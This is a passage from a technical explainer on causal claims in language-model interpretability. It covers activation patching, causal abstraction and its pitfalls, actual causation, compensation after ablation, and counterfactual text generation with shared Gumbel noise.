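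The direction in the residual stream has better support. The heads that write to it are heads that turn the name movers away from the repeated name. It is also close to the direction the name movers are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied to Makelov and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group argued, among other things, that an explanation found by alignment search is still useful because it lets people predict and control the network. That is a fair defence of the method as a tool for control, but it does not establish whether the network normally works as the explanation describes.

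Their other argument, as a later paper describes it, was that a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that the next step ignores, so a disconnected part does not by itself make a direction spurious. Makelov and colleagues concede something similar about their tiny network, where rotating the hidden layer's coordinates puts the suspicious direction in the place of the third unit. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The full set of results for the MLP, including the failure of the whole-activation patch, is therefore stronger evidence that the direction is spurious than the disconnected part alone.

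### Other prompts

Researchers measure an average effect over a particular set of prompts. The same change to an activation can have a different average effect, or none, on another set, just as the fictitious drug's average effect depended on the mix of patients.

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to look for prompts on which GPT-2 Small would fail. Because the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, they repeated the right name as well, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of sentences, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The circuit thus led to a correct prediction about new prompts. But heads in the circuit also responded to the second "Mary",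 which was absent from the original sentences, and Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the result.

Joshi and colleagues cite work by Tan and others in which a probe is highly accurate but steering along its direction doesn't reliably change behaviour, and work by Miller and others on circuits that are brittle when the inputs change. In their refusal example, increasing refusals under the tested conditions doesn't show that an intervention will stop new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. A company that wants to rely on steering needs to test the method on the kinds of prompts it expects and check individual results, because an average can hide prompts where steering does nothing or makes matters worse.

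### Testing an algorithm by causal abstraction

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and test whether a network carries it out. The test, known as causal abstraction, compares two structural causal models, one for the algorithm and one for the network. Take the schoolbook method for adding two-digit numbers, in which one carries a 1 to the tens column if the last digits add up to 10 or more:

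1. Choose two sums, such as 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't.
2. Work out what the algorithm gives for the first sum with the carry from the second. Without its carry, 27 + 64 comes to 81 instead of 91.
3. Run the network on 27 + 64, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from its run on 18 + 11.
4. Check whether the network also answers 81.

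Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. This is a more demanding test than checking whether a patch changes the output, because the new output must match the algorithm's exactly.

The carry might not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers first translate a layer's activations into new coordinates using an invertible function called an alignment map, usually a rotation. They then swap one or more of these coordinates and translate back. For example, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that Geiger and others trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". No group of neurons corresponded to the intermediate step "the first two are the same", but after a rotation, one or more coordinates did.

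The definition doesn't require the map to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible map is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it performs. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation in each layer can produce each output, that the network has enough neurons in the right order, and that it solves the task. Roughly, because the activations differ for every input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them. It can then set new activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

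The experiments went further than the theorem, because they found high accuracy even in networks that couldn't do the task. They tested an algorithm for name completion on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave near-perfect scores from the start. With linear maps, the score rose roughly with the model's ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

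Probes have a similar problem, as Hewitt and Liang found that a powerful probe could learn random labels. One response is to test the map on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, so it had not found a general mechanism. A test on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this, because the maps did well on those.

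Another response is to limit the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementation this way, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. It also compares the worry to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out any computation. Linear maps are the usual choice, and the paper notes that as of 2025 nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stored such a variable non-linearly. Some small networks do, however. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but point out that the test then relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which the test itself cannot confirm.

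### Misleading linear maps

In a follow-up paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps can also mislead. They invented a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They then searched Pythia 1B for a variable that implements the rule, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Swapping the variable they found strongly changed the relative probabilities of singular and plural verbs, as if the model followed the rule.

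The model did have a direction that separated masculine from feminine subjects, and another that affected the number of the verb. The map joined them, so that a difference in gender pushed the verb towards the plural. This is like the misleading patch in the tiny copying network, except that here both directions may be active in normal use, although they are unrelated to each other. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a variable whenever the two directions exist and separate the activations clearly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, although rotations alone fitted much less well in their experiments.

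Unlike the gender rule, the hypothesis that a model uses a carry when it adds is reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, and the same kind of map found a variable that behaved like the carry when researchers swapped it. But the map had picked out two dimensions. One direction within them separated sums with a carry from sums without, while changing the activations along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. When the researchers removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%.

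For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could be the same one that changed the verb, and each prompt's activation already lay in the region that produces its own verb form. Researchers can therefore expose a false match that the swapping test accepts by checking for this alignment and by removing the variable to see whether the model does worse on the task. As with the name movers, though, other parts of a network may compensate for what researchers remove, so Sutter and colleagues treat the small drop in performance on addition as strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't use the variable they found.

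## Counterfactual claims about one run of a deterministic network

Patching results are usually averages over many prompts, which puts them on Rung 2. But people also want to explain single runs that are already over. If a model complied with a harmful request, would it have refused had one of its activations been different? In the drug example, even someone who knew every function could give only a probability that a particular patient would have survived, because nobody could see whether that patient was resistant. For a neural network, there is an argument that the answer can be exact:

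1. Anyone who has the network's weights knows all of its functions.
2. If the model always outputs its most probable next word, instead of sampling, the output depends only on the weights and the prompt. The prompt is then the only background variable, and the researcher knows it.
3. In a structural causal model where no variable causes itself, the background variables determine all the others, both before and after someone replaces a function with a constant.
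4. Rerunning the prompt with one activation replaced therefore gives the output that this run would have had.

Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual are simple for one run of a deterministic network. There is nothing left to infer in the abduction step, the action step replaces an activation, and the prediction step runs the later layers.

The literature supports the premises. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat a run of a language model as a deterministic structural causal model whose background variable is the prompt. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the third premise as a general property of such models. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, writes that "everyone agrees" one can find out what a deterministic model would have replied to another prompt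 by simply running it on that prompt. The conclusion about changing an activation partway through a run is an inference from the definition of Yₓ(u), with the prompt as u.

Beckers adds that turning off sampling makes a model "at least approximately" deterministic. A careful researcher would therefore first rerun the unchanged prompt to check that the output stays the same.

The argument also applies to sets of prompts. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts in a test set, and still refuses half after an ablation. The ablation may have changed no answers or reversed all of them. Similarly, a medical treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. No trial on patients could distinguish these two cases, but a researcher can run every prompt with and without the ablation and count the answers that changed.

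### What a patch holds fixed

Joshi and colleagues doubt that patching reaches Rung 3. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have output if its layer 5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". For them, abduction means inferring the factors, beyond the recorded activations, that explain this particular run, and prediction means computing the new output with those factors held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the action step and lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. They therefore call most counterfactual claims in interpretability "L2 claims narrated counterfactually", where L2 is Rung 2.

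The first argument can be answered for claims about one deterministic run. Without sampling, the weights and the prompt determine every activation, so a rerun with both fixed reproduces even the activations that nobody recorded. Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual output as the one an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed. They leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide, but by their definition the two coincide whenever the claim is about how a specified change to an activation would have affected one deterministic run.

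We can work out the answer in this example without patching anything. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, the layer 5 activation is the network's whole state at that point, and later layers depend on the prompt only through it. Replacing all of it therefore gives whatever the model outputs for the Colosseum prompt, presumably "Rome". The same is true of every other layer, so the counterfactual is exact but doesn't distinguish layer 5 from the rest. To find out where the network handles location, a researcher would have to patch something smaller, such as the activation at a single word.

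The objection is much stronger against claims about concepts. Suppose someone says that the model would have answered "Rome" had it represented the tower as being in Rome. The Colosseum activation probably also carries information about amphitheatres and ancient history, so patching it in changes more than the city. The weights determine what the network computes from any set of activations, but not which activations represent "the same tower in another city". Identifying those activations requires a tested account of how the network stores the concept, and such an account can fit the network well and still be wrong, as happened with the supposed carry variable in Llama.

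Even "had this neuron been off" can be ambiguous. Ahmad and colleagues study pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. They place each activation on a scale where +1 is its actual value, −1 is its value for the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one, setting it to zero puts it at −4, far beyond its value for the false statement. If the two values are 1 and −1, setting it to zero puts it at exactly 0. So the same ablation can be a large change in one run and a small one in another. Each result is an exact counterfactual, but averaging them mixes changes of different sizes.

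Joshi and colleagues point out that an exact answer for one run does not carry over to other prompts. Researchers can rerun the network on every prompt they have, but not on prompts that users have yet to write.

Joshi and colleagues also say that a claim of necessity needs a structural model "specifying what is held fixed". By default, the network's own functions recompute everything after the change. But a researcher who removes an attention head can instead keep the later heads at their original activations. Both procedures give exact answers, but the answers may differ, so the researcher has to say which procedure the claim refers to.

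### Redundant causes

Mueller describes two problems with identifying what caused an output that remain even when we can compute counterfactuals. One is redundancy. Suppose part of a network computes y = max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and in one run both are 1. The table compares this with a network that adds a and b instead.

| Change to the run | max(a, b) | a + b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
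| Set a to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the max network, removing either activation alone leaves y at 1. By the "but for" test, then, neither activation caused y to be 1, although removing both would have made y 0. The problem is the test rather than the evidence, because every entry in the table is already an exact Rung 3 answer.

Mueller suspects that ablation studies miss many components for this reason, since engineers can remove much of a trained network with little loss of performance. But Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated exact redundancy of this kind in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, as in the right-hand column, so removing any one of them measurably changes the effect.

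A researcher could look for redundant causes by removing components in combination, but GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone have more than 10⁴³ subsets. Mueller suggests adding one component at a time to a growing set, and also switching components on in runs where they are off. The second method finds both a and b in a run where both are 0, because setting either to 1 raises y to 1. But the original question was about a different run, where both were 1.

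Preemption is a related case, in which one cause acts first and stops another from acting. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Mueller classes the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small as preemption. They are easier to find than exact redundancy, because a researcher can remove the components already known to matter and see which others start to have an effect.

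### Chains of causes

Mueller also raises the problem that counterfactual dependence does not always pass along a chain. In an example credited to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not rolled, and would not have survived without ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never rolled. David Lewis defined causation as a chain of dependences, so on his account the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

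Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* (2016), asks when such chains hold. Suppose that the second event would not have happened but for the first, and the third would not have happened but for the second. The third then depends on the first if two conditions are met:

- For every value that the middle variable can take, some value of the first variable produces it.
- The middle variable is on every causal path from the first variable to the third.

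The hiker's case fails the condition about paths, because the boulder causes the ducking but also threatens the hiker directly. Another of Halpern's examples fails the condition about values. A dog bites Jim's right hand, so he uses his left hand to press a button that sets off a bomb. The bite caused the left-handed press, and without a press there would have been no explosion. But Jim would have pressed the button even without the bite, so no change to the dog's behaviour could produce the value "no press".

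These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Halpern also gives necessary and sufficient conditions, but checking them amounts to changing the first variable and seeing whether the third changes, so they don't save a researcher any experiments.

Mueller expects chains to fail often in neural networks, where each component depends on many earlier ones and can affect the output along many paths. Mueller suggests that chains would hold if the middle variable were the whole residual stream at the end of a layer, since all information passes through it. This choice meets the condition about paths but not the condition about values. For example, replacing "big" with "large" in a prompt changes the residual stream, and some changes to the residual stream change the output, but the model may well give the same output for both words.

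Methods for finding circuits need a way to handle such chains. One chain consists of the number features that Mueller added to the circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, with a step in each of the first three layers. Mueller also found a second chain that starts with features active on all commas and continues with features active only on commas in lists of numbers.

The same search found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than how Pythia continues sequences. Including every local dependence would soon make the circuit unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some of them, using more varied texts to filter out the incidental ones, and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects.

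### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause*, a cause of one particular event, that handles redundancy better than the "but for" test. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given case if it meets three conditions, where X may be one variable or several:

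1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′ and a set W of other variables such that, if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the "but for" test. To apply the definition to Suzy and Billy, Halpern includes a separate variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

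The definition suggests testing a component that has backups, such as a name mover, by removing it, keeping the backup heads at their activations from the original run, and checking whether the answer changes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran a very similar experiment on GPT-2 Small, though they don't present it as a test of actual causation. When they removed the three name movers and froze the heads their method had identified as backups, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. It had barely changed when those heads were free to respond.

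For y = max(a, b) with both activations at 1, the 2015 version treats "a = 1 and b = 1" as one joint cause. Neither is a cause alone, because holding b at its actual value of 1 keeps y at 1 whatever happens to a. The earlier versions also allowed other variables to be set, within limits, to values they did not actually have. Setting b to 0 makes y depend on a, so under those versions a is a cause by itself, and so is b by the same reasoning.

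One drawback of the definition is that its verdict depends on which variables the model includes, as Halpern shows with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. The same can happen in a network. Suppose a and b are always 0 or 1, and the network computes their maximum as y = b + c, where c is a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. When a and b are both 1, c is 0. If we hold c at 0 and set b to 0, y falls to 0, so b = 1 is a cause on its own once the model includes c. But a = 1 is not even part of a cause, because setting a to 0 leaves y at 1. Swapping a and b gives a network that computes the same function, but in that network a = 1 is the cause.

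Halpern considers this sensitivity a strength because someone who includes the details of a mechanism presumably cares about them. The sensitivity means that a list of causes among a network's attention heads may not match a list among its neurons, even for the same run.

The definition also accepts any alternative value x′, however far-fetched. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who runs away from a ticking bomb that he could have defused with a secret 100-digit code. If he had entered the code, the bomb would not have exploded, so by the definition his running away caused the explosion, even if he didn't know the code. Activations raise a similar worry, because a component may have thousands of numbers, and some extreme setting of them might change the output even if no real prompt would produce that setting. A researcher could allow only values that occur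 on real prompts, similar to how Halpern adds information about what is normal to the definition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), but the network's weights don't determine whether to add this restriction.

Finding actual causes can also require searching through many sets W. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the 2015 version partly because it has lower computational complexity than earlier versions. No version fits everyone's judgements about every case, and *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a widespread consensus that no definition could. Halpern claims only that the 2015 version is useful. Researchers who say that one component caused an output therefore need to state the definition and variables they used, even when they can compute every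 counterfactual involved.

### Compensation after ablation

When researchers remove part of a network, other parts can compensate, as GPT-2 Small's backup heads do for its name movers. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the three name movers and the eight documented backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component to any method that measures components one at a time in the intact network. They therefore compare the effect of removing each head before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much that effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads,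 which did similar damage, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups thus respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups are dormant. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 of them changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level.

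Of these, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which oppose the signal in normal runs and oppose it less as it weakens. On this account, much of the apparent repair is a reduction in opposition that was already there. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit behaved the same way. The evidence comes from only two tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

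In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name in the name-completion task, and measured weaker suppression of that name separately from the network's other responses. Removing the ten most important of these heads in GPT-2 XL led the rest of the network to restore 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the right name's score, 0.51 came from stronger support by other components, and the rest came from rescaling before the output.

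Compensation can occur even when nothing is deleted. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten such heads in Pythia 410M at low precision, using a deliberately poor method, the heads' own contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54.

Compensation varied greatly with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the right answer. If everything else had stayed fixed, the logit difference would have fallen by 0.5 in every model. When the other components could change, it ended up about 0.05 above its original value in the model with 410 million parameters, but about 0.38 below it in the model with 12 billion. Someone who ran only the usual ablation on the smaller model could conclude that these heads did not contribute to the answer. In the larger model, the measured effect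 would be much closer to their direct contribution. The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models, but Gupta and colleagues tested only this task, so it may not hold for other behaviours or for much larger models.

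## Counterfactual outputs of language models that sample

Rerunning a model gives an exact counterfactual only if the model always outputs its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Most language models instead draw each token at random from probabilities that the network computes. Suppose a model has replied "blue" to a question about its favourite colour, and we want to know what it would have replied to a slightly different question. If we send it the new question, we get one of many possible replies, and even the original question might not produce "blue" again. Because the weights and the prompt do not determine the output, we have to decide whether the random draws stay the same when the prompt changes.

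### Reusing the noise

Two groups independently proposed keeping the luck the same: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Both treat sampling as part of a structural causal model, with random noise as a background variable. For every token t in the vocabulary, the sampler draws an independent number G(t) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. It then outputs the token with the highest total

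log p(t) + G(t)

where p(t) is the token's probability. This "Gumbel-max" rule selects each token with exactly probability p(t), so nobody could tell from the replies that the model uses it. But it separates what the network computes, log p(t), from the luck, G(t). To find the counterfactual reply, we run the network on the other prompt, add the same noise at each position, and again take the token with the highest total.

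Chatzi and colleagues know the noise because they record the state of the random number generator at each step. Ravfogel and colleagues also want counterfactuals for text whose noise nobody recorded, so they infer it. For each token in the text, they do the following:

1. Draw a value for the winning total from a Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a total for every other token, allowing only values below the winning one.
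3. Subtract log p(t) from each total to get the noise.

Inferring the sampling noise from the original text is Pearl's abduction step. The text doesn't determine the noise completely, so repeating the procedure can give several counterfactual texts for one original. If a counterfactual text is longer than the original, the extra positions get new noise.

Both groups chose the Gumbel-max rule partly because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in 2019. Suppose the model drew token y, and let p and q be the token probabilities under the actual prompt and the other prompt. Stability allows a different token z to replace y only if

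q(z)/p(z) > q(y)/p(y)

For the output to change from y to z, z's probability has to grow by a larger factor than y's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model draws A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, it would still have drawn A. If the other prompt doesn't change the probabilities, the output can't change.

### Three answers for three tokens

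Suppose a model can output only A, B or C. Under the actual prompt their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and under the other prompt they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The model drew B. Would it have drawn B under the other prompt?

With shared Gumbel noise, each output's noise is the same under both prompts, and the output with the highest sum of log-probability and noise is sampled. Under the actual prompt, A and B are equally probable and B is twice as probable as C. B was sampled, so its noise was higher than A's. Under the other prompt, B is twice as probable as A, so it still has a higher total than A. But B and C are now equally probable, so B has a higher total than C only if its noise is higher. B is therefore sampled under both prompts exactly when its noise is the highest of the three, which by symmetry has probability 1/3. B is sampled under the actual prompt with probability 0.4,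 so the probability that it would also have been sampled under the other prompt, given that it was sampled under the actual one, is (1/3)/0.4, or 5/6.

Another common sampler draws one uniform number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the tokens in a fixed order. With the order A, B, C, token B covers 0.4 to 0.8 under the actual prompt and 0.2 to 0.6 under the other. The model produced B, so the number fell between 0.4 and 0.8. Half of that interval also gives B under the other prompt, so the probability that the model would still have produced B is 1/2.

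With a fresh draw, nothing carries over from the actual run, and the answer is B's ordinary probability of 0.4.

| Sampling rule | A under the other prompt | B under the other prompt | C under the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| One uniform number, order A, B, C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fresh draw | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three rules give the right token probabilities under both prompts, so we could not tell which answer is correct from any number of test runs on the two prompts. Those probabilities allow any answer from 0 to 1. A noise variable could list the token the model would draw under each prompt. The probabilities determine how often each token appears under each prompt, but not how the tokens pair up across prompts. For example, if B pairs with B in 40% of cases, A with A in 20%, A with C in 20% and C with C in 20%, the answer is 1. If B instead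 pairs with C in 40% of cases, A with A in 20%, A with B in 20% and C with B in 20%, the answer is 0.

Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, call such a pairing a coupling and note that infinitely many couplings fit the same two sets of probabilities. The gap between Rungs 2 and 3 therefore exists even in a system whose weights we know completely.

Counterfactual stability narrows the range of possible answers but doesn't determine a single one. In the example, C's probability grows by the largest factor, so an output of C must stay C. These cases make up half of C's 40% probability under the other prompt, so at most 20% can come from B. At least half of the B cases must therefore stay B, and stability allows any answer from 1/2 to 1. The fresh draw violates stability because it sometimes replaces B with A. The uniform number happens to satisfy it here, but need not in general.

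Ravfogel and colleagues object that the uniform number makes the answer depend on an arbitrary ordering of the vocabulary. If we put B first in the example, B occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.4 under both prompts, and the answer changes from 1/2 to 1. They also argue for Gumbel noise. Suppose we add independent noise to each option's fixed score and choose the option with the highest sum, as in a model of human judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. If the scores are the network's own and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise produces the network's probabilities. But nothing shows that a language model has to choose this way, and they describe their use of Thurstone's model as mainly "an appeal to precedent".

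### Stories, census records and edited facts

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story about a captain. The model wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a Golden Isle and loses everything. They changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it followed Lyra's story for one sentence and the start of the next, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. Since the noise was the same, the difference must come from the new name. Removing the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

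They also tested two models on 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations. They replaced one token in each reply, regenerated what followed, and counted the edits needed to turn the new text into the old. Reusing Gumbel noise kept the text closer to the original than new noise did. Reusing a uniform number helped less. Gumbel noise kept its advantage when the models sampled only from their most probable tokens, a common practice that can violate stability.

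In another experiment, the models generated fictional census records, and Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex or race of each person. Most of the men that Llama generated would have had the same or a lower income had they been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income had they been men. This pattern was not visible in the original records, because the men and women in them had the same median income.

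Sharing noise changes which pairs of records we compare, but not how often each income occurs after the change. New noise would therefore give the same average difference in income, apart from sampling error, so that average is a Rung 2 quantity. The number of people whose income would have stayed the same is a Rung 3 quantity. It depends on the sampling rule, and another coupling could give a different number.

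Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. They edited GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, to place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. They also steered models towards honesty or from male to female biographies, and compared Llama 3 8B with a version trained to follow instructions. To look for side effects, they had each original model continue 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia, inferred the sampling noise behind each continuation, and reused it to generate what the altered model would have written. The openings had little to do with the changes, so an ideal edit would have left the continuations unchanged.

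None of the changes was that precise. The factual edits were the most precise, with an edit distance of about 10% to 15% of the text. In one example, instruction training changed an Egyptian weightlifter in the text into a squash player. Small differences accumulate because each new token affects all later ones.

Shared noise suits this test because an edit that didn't affect the probabilities would leave every sentence unchanged. With new noise, even an unedited model would have written different sentences, so the distance would have reflected randomness in sampling as well as the edit's side effects. The exact percentages still depend on the choice of Gumbel noise.

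On 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris, the edit put the museum in Rome in only 54.6% of the counterfactuals and left it in Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and its founding date changed from 1308 to 1108.

### A new run as the counterfactual

Beckers thinks the shared noise is unnecessary. He represents a sampling model as a nondeterministic causal model, in which each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values its direct causes can take. These distributions replace functions and background noise. From a run, we learn what value a variable took given the actual values of its causes, but nothing about what value it would have taken given others.

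The whole prompt is a direct cause of every token a language model outputs, so changing the prompt changes the causes of every token. The actual run then places no constraint on the counterfactual reply, and Beckers proves that counterfactual replies have the same distribution as ordinary replies to the other prompt. To find out what the model might have replied, we can run it on that prompt as many times as we like. In the three-token example, the answer is 0.4. Anyone who can use the model can do this, even if its owner keeps the weights and sampler secret.

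Under this approach, questions about a prompt have the same numerical answers on all three rungs. This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which is about structural causal models. Beckers adds that the questions still differ in meaning, because one is about what happens and another about what might have happened. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) likewise argues that structural causal models are sufficient but not necessary for counterfactuals. Beckers thinks Pearl's account suits systems that only look random because we don't know the background conditions, while his own suits systems that really are random, so he doesn't see the two as rivals.

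It isn't obvious which kind of system a language model is. On what Beckers calls the literal reading, it is a program on a deterministic computer that calculates seemingly random numbers from a starting value such as the time of day. Counterfactuals then depend on irrelevant details, so "What if the prompt had been different?" could have a different answer from "What if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday?" On the idealised reading, the model is a set of probabilities, and we treat its samples as truly random however the computer generates them. Beckers prefers this reading because it fits what people intend a language model to be and how computer scientists usually interpret programs with random steps.

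He argues that the Gumbel approach fits neither reading. It includes the sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but also lets researchers replace the sampler and say that the model is still the same. This criticism doesn't apply to every system. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard sampler in PyTorch, a popular software library, already uses the Gumbel-max rule, so researchers who study a model that runs on this sampler don't have to replace it.

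### The bias towards the actual output

Beckers regards counterfactual stability as a bias towards the actual output, which helps with some tasks and hinders others. It hinders counterfactual explanation, which looks for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different reply. In the three-token example, the output changes with probability 1/6 under shared Gumbel noise, compared with 0.6 for a fresh draw, so someone using shared noise would find fewer such changes to the prompt.

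However, drawing afresh may overstate the prompt's effect. B has probability 0.4 under both prompts, but the output still changes 60% of the time because the model is drawing again. Beckers gives a more extreme example, though he uses it to illustrate how strong the bias is. A model picks one of 1,000 answers with equal probability, whichever of two prompts it gets. Stability implies that it would certainly have given the same answer to the other prompt. With a fresh draw, the probability of the same answer is 1/1,000, even though the prompt makes no difference to the probabilities. Comparing the reply's probability under the two prompts is a better way to find out which words in a prompt mattered, and it requires no assumption about noise.

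For those who want stability, Beckers shows how to impose it without Gumbel noise. The method takes the model's probabilities under the other prompt, excludes the tokens that stability rules out, and rescales the rest. In the three-token example, this excludes A and leaves B and C with 1/2 each. The method also avoids a side effect of Gumbel noise. In one of Beckers's examples, the token the model drew is impossible under the other prompt, where the two remaining tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Stability allows both, but shared Gumbel noise shifts their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers finds no reason for this shift in the actual output.

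His method doesn't preserve the model's probabilities on average. In the three-token example, averaging over everything the model might have drawn under the actual prompt gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.08, 0.36 and 0.56 under the other prompt, whereas the model's real probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Shared Gumbel noise and the fresh draw both average to the real probabilities. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that any well-defined counterfactual method should do so, since a population's average response is just the average of its members' responses. By that standard, we can use the rescaled probabilities to select outputs for some purpose, but they don't measure how often the model would have given each reply.

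### Keeping the meaning instead of the words

Pona and colleagues object that shared noise preserves the token a model chose rather than what the token meant. In their example, a language model playing a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the animal. Shared noise makes the token "2" more likely again, so the cautious choice to hide from the bear makes the reckless choice to face the lion more likely.

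They propose to work with an abstraction of the output, such as whether an action is cautious. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the abstraction's actual value, "cautious", to infer the noise behind it.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely a cautious action is in the other situation.
3. Take the actions the model might choose there, and reweight them to match.

In the jungle, this favours the options that avoid the lion, whatever their numbers. It requires only samples from the model, though possibly many of them. The abstraction can come from human labels, a trained classifier, or another language model that sorts outputs into groups.

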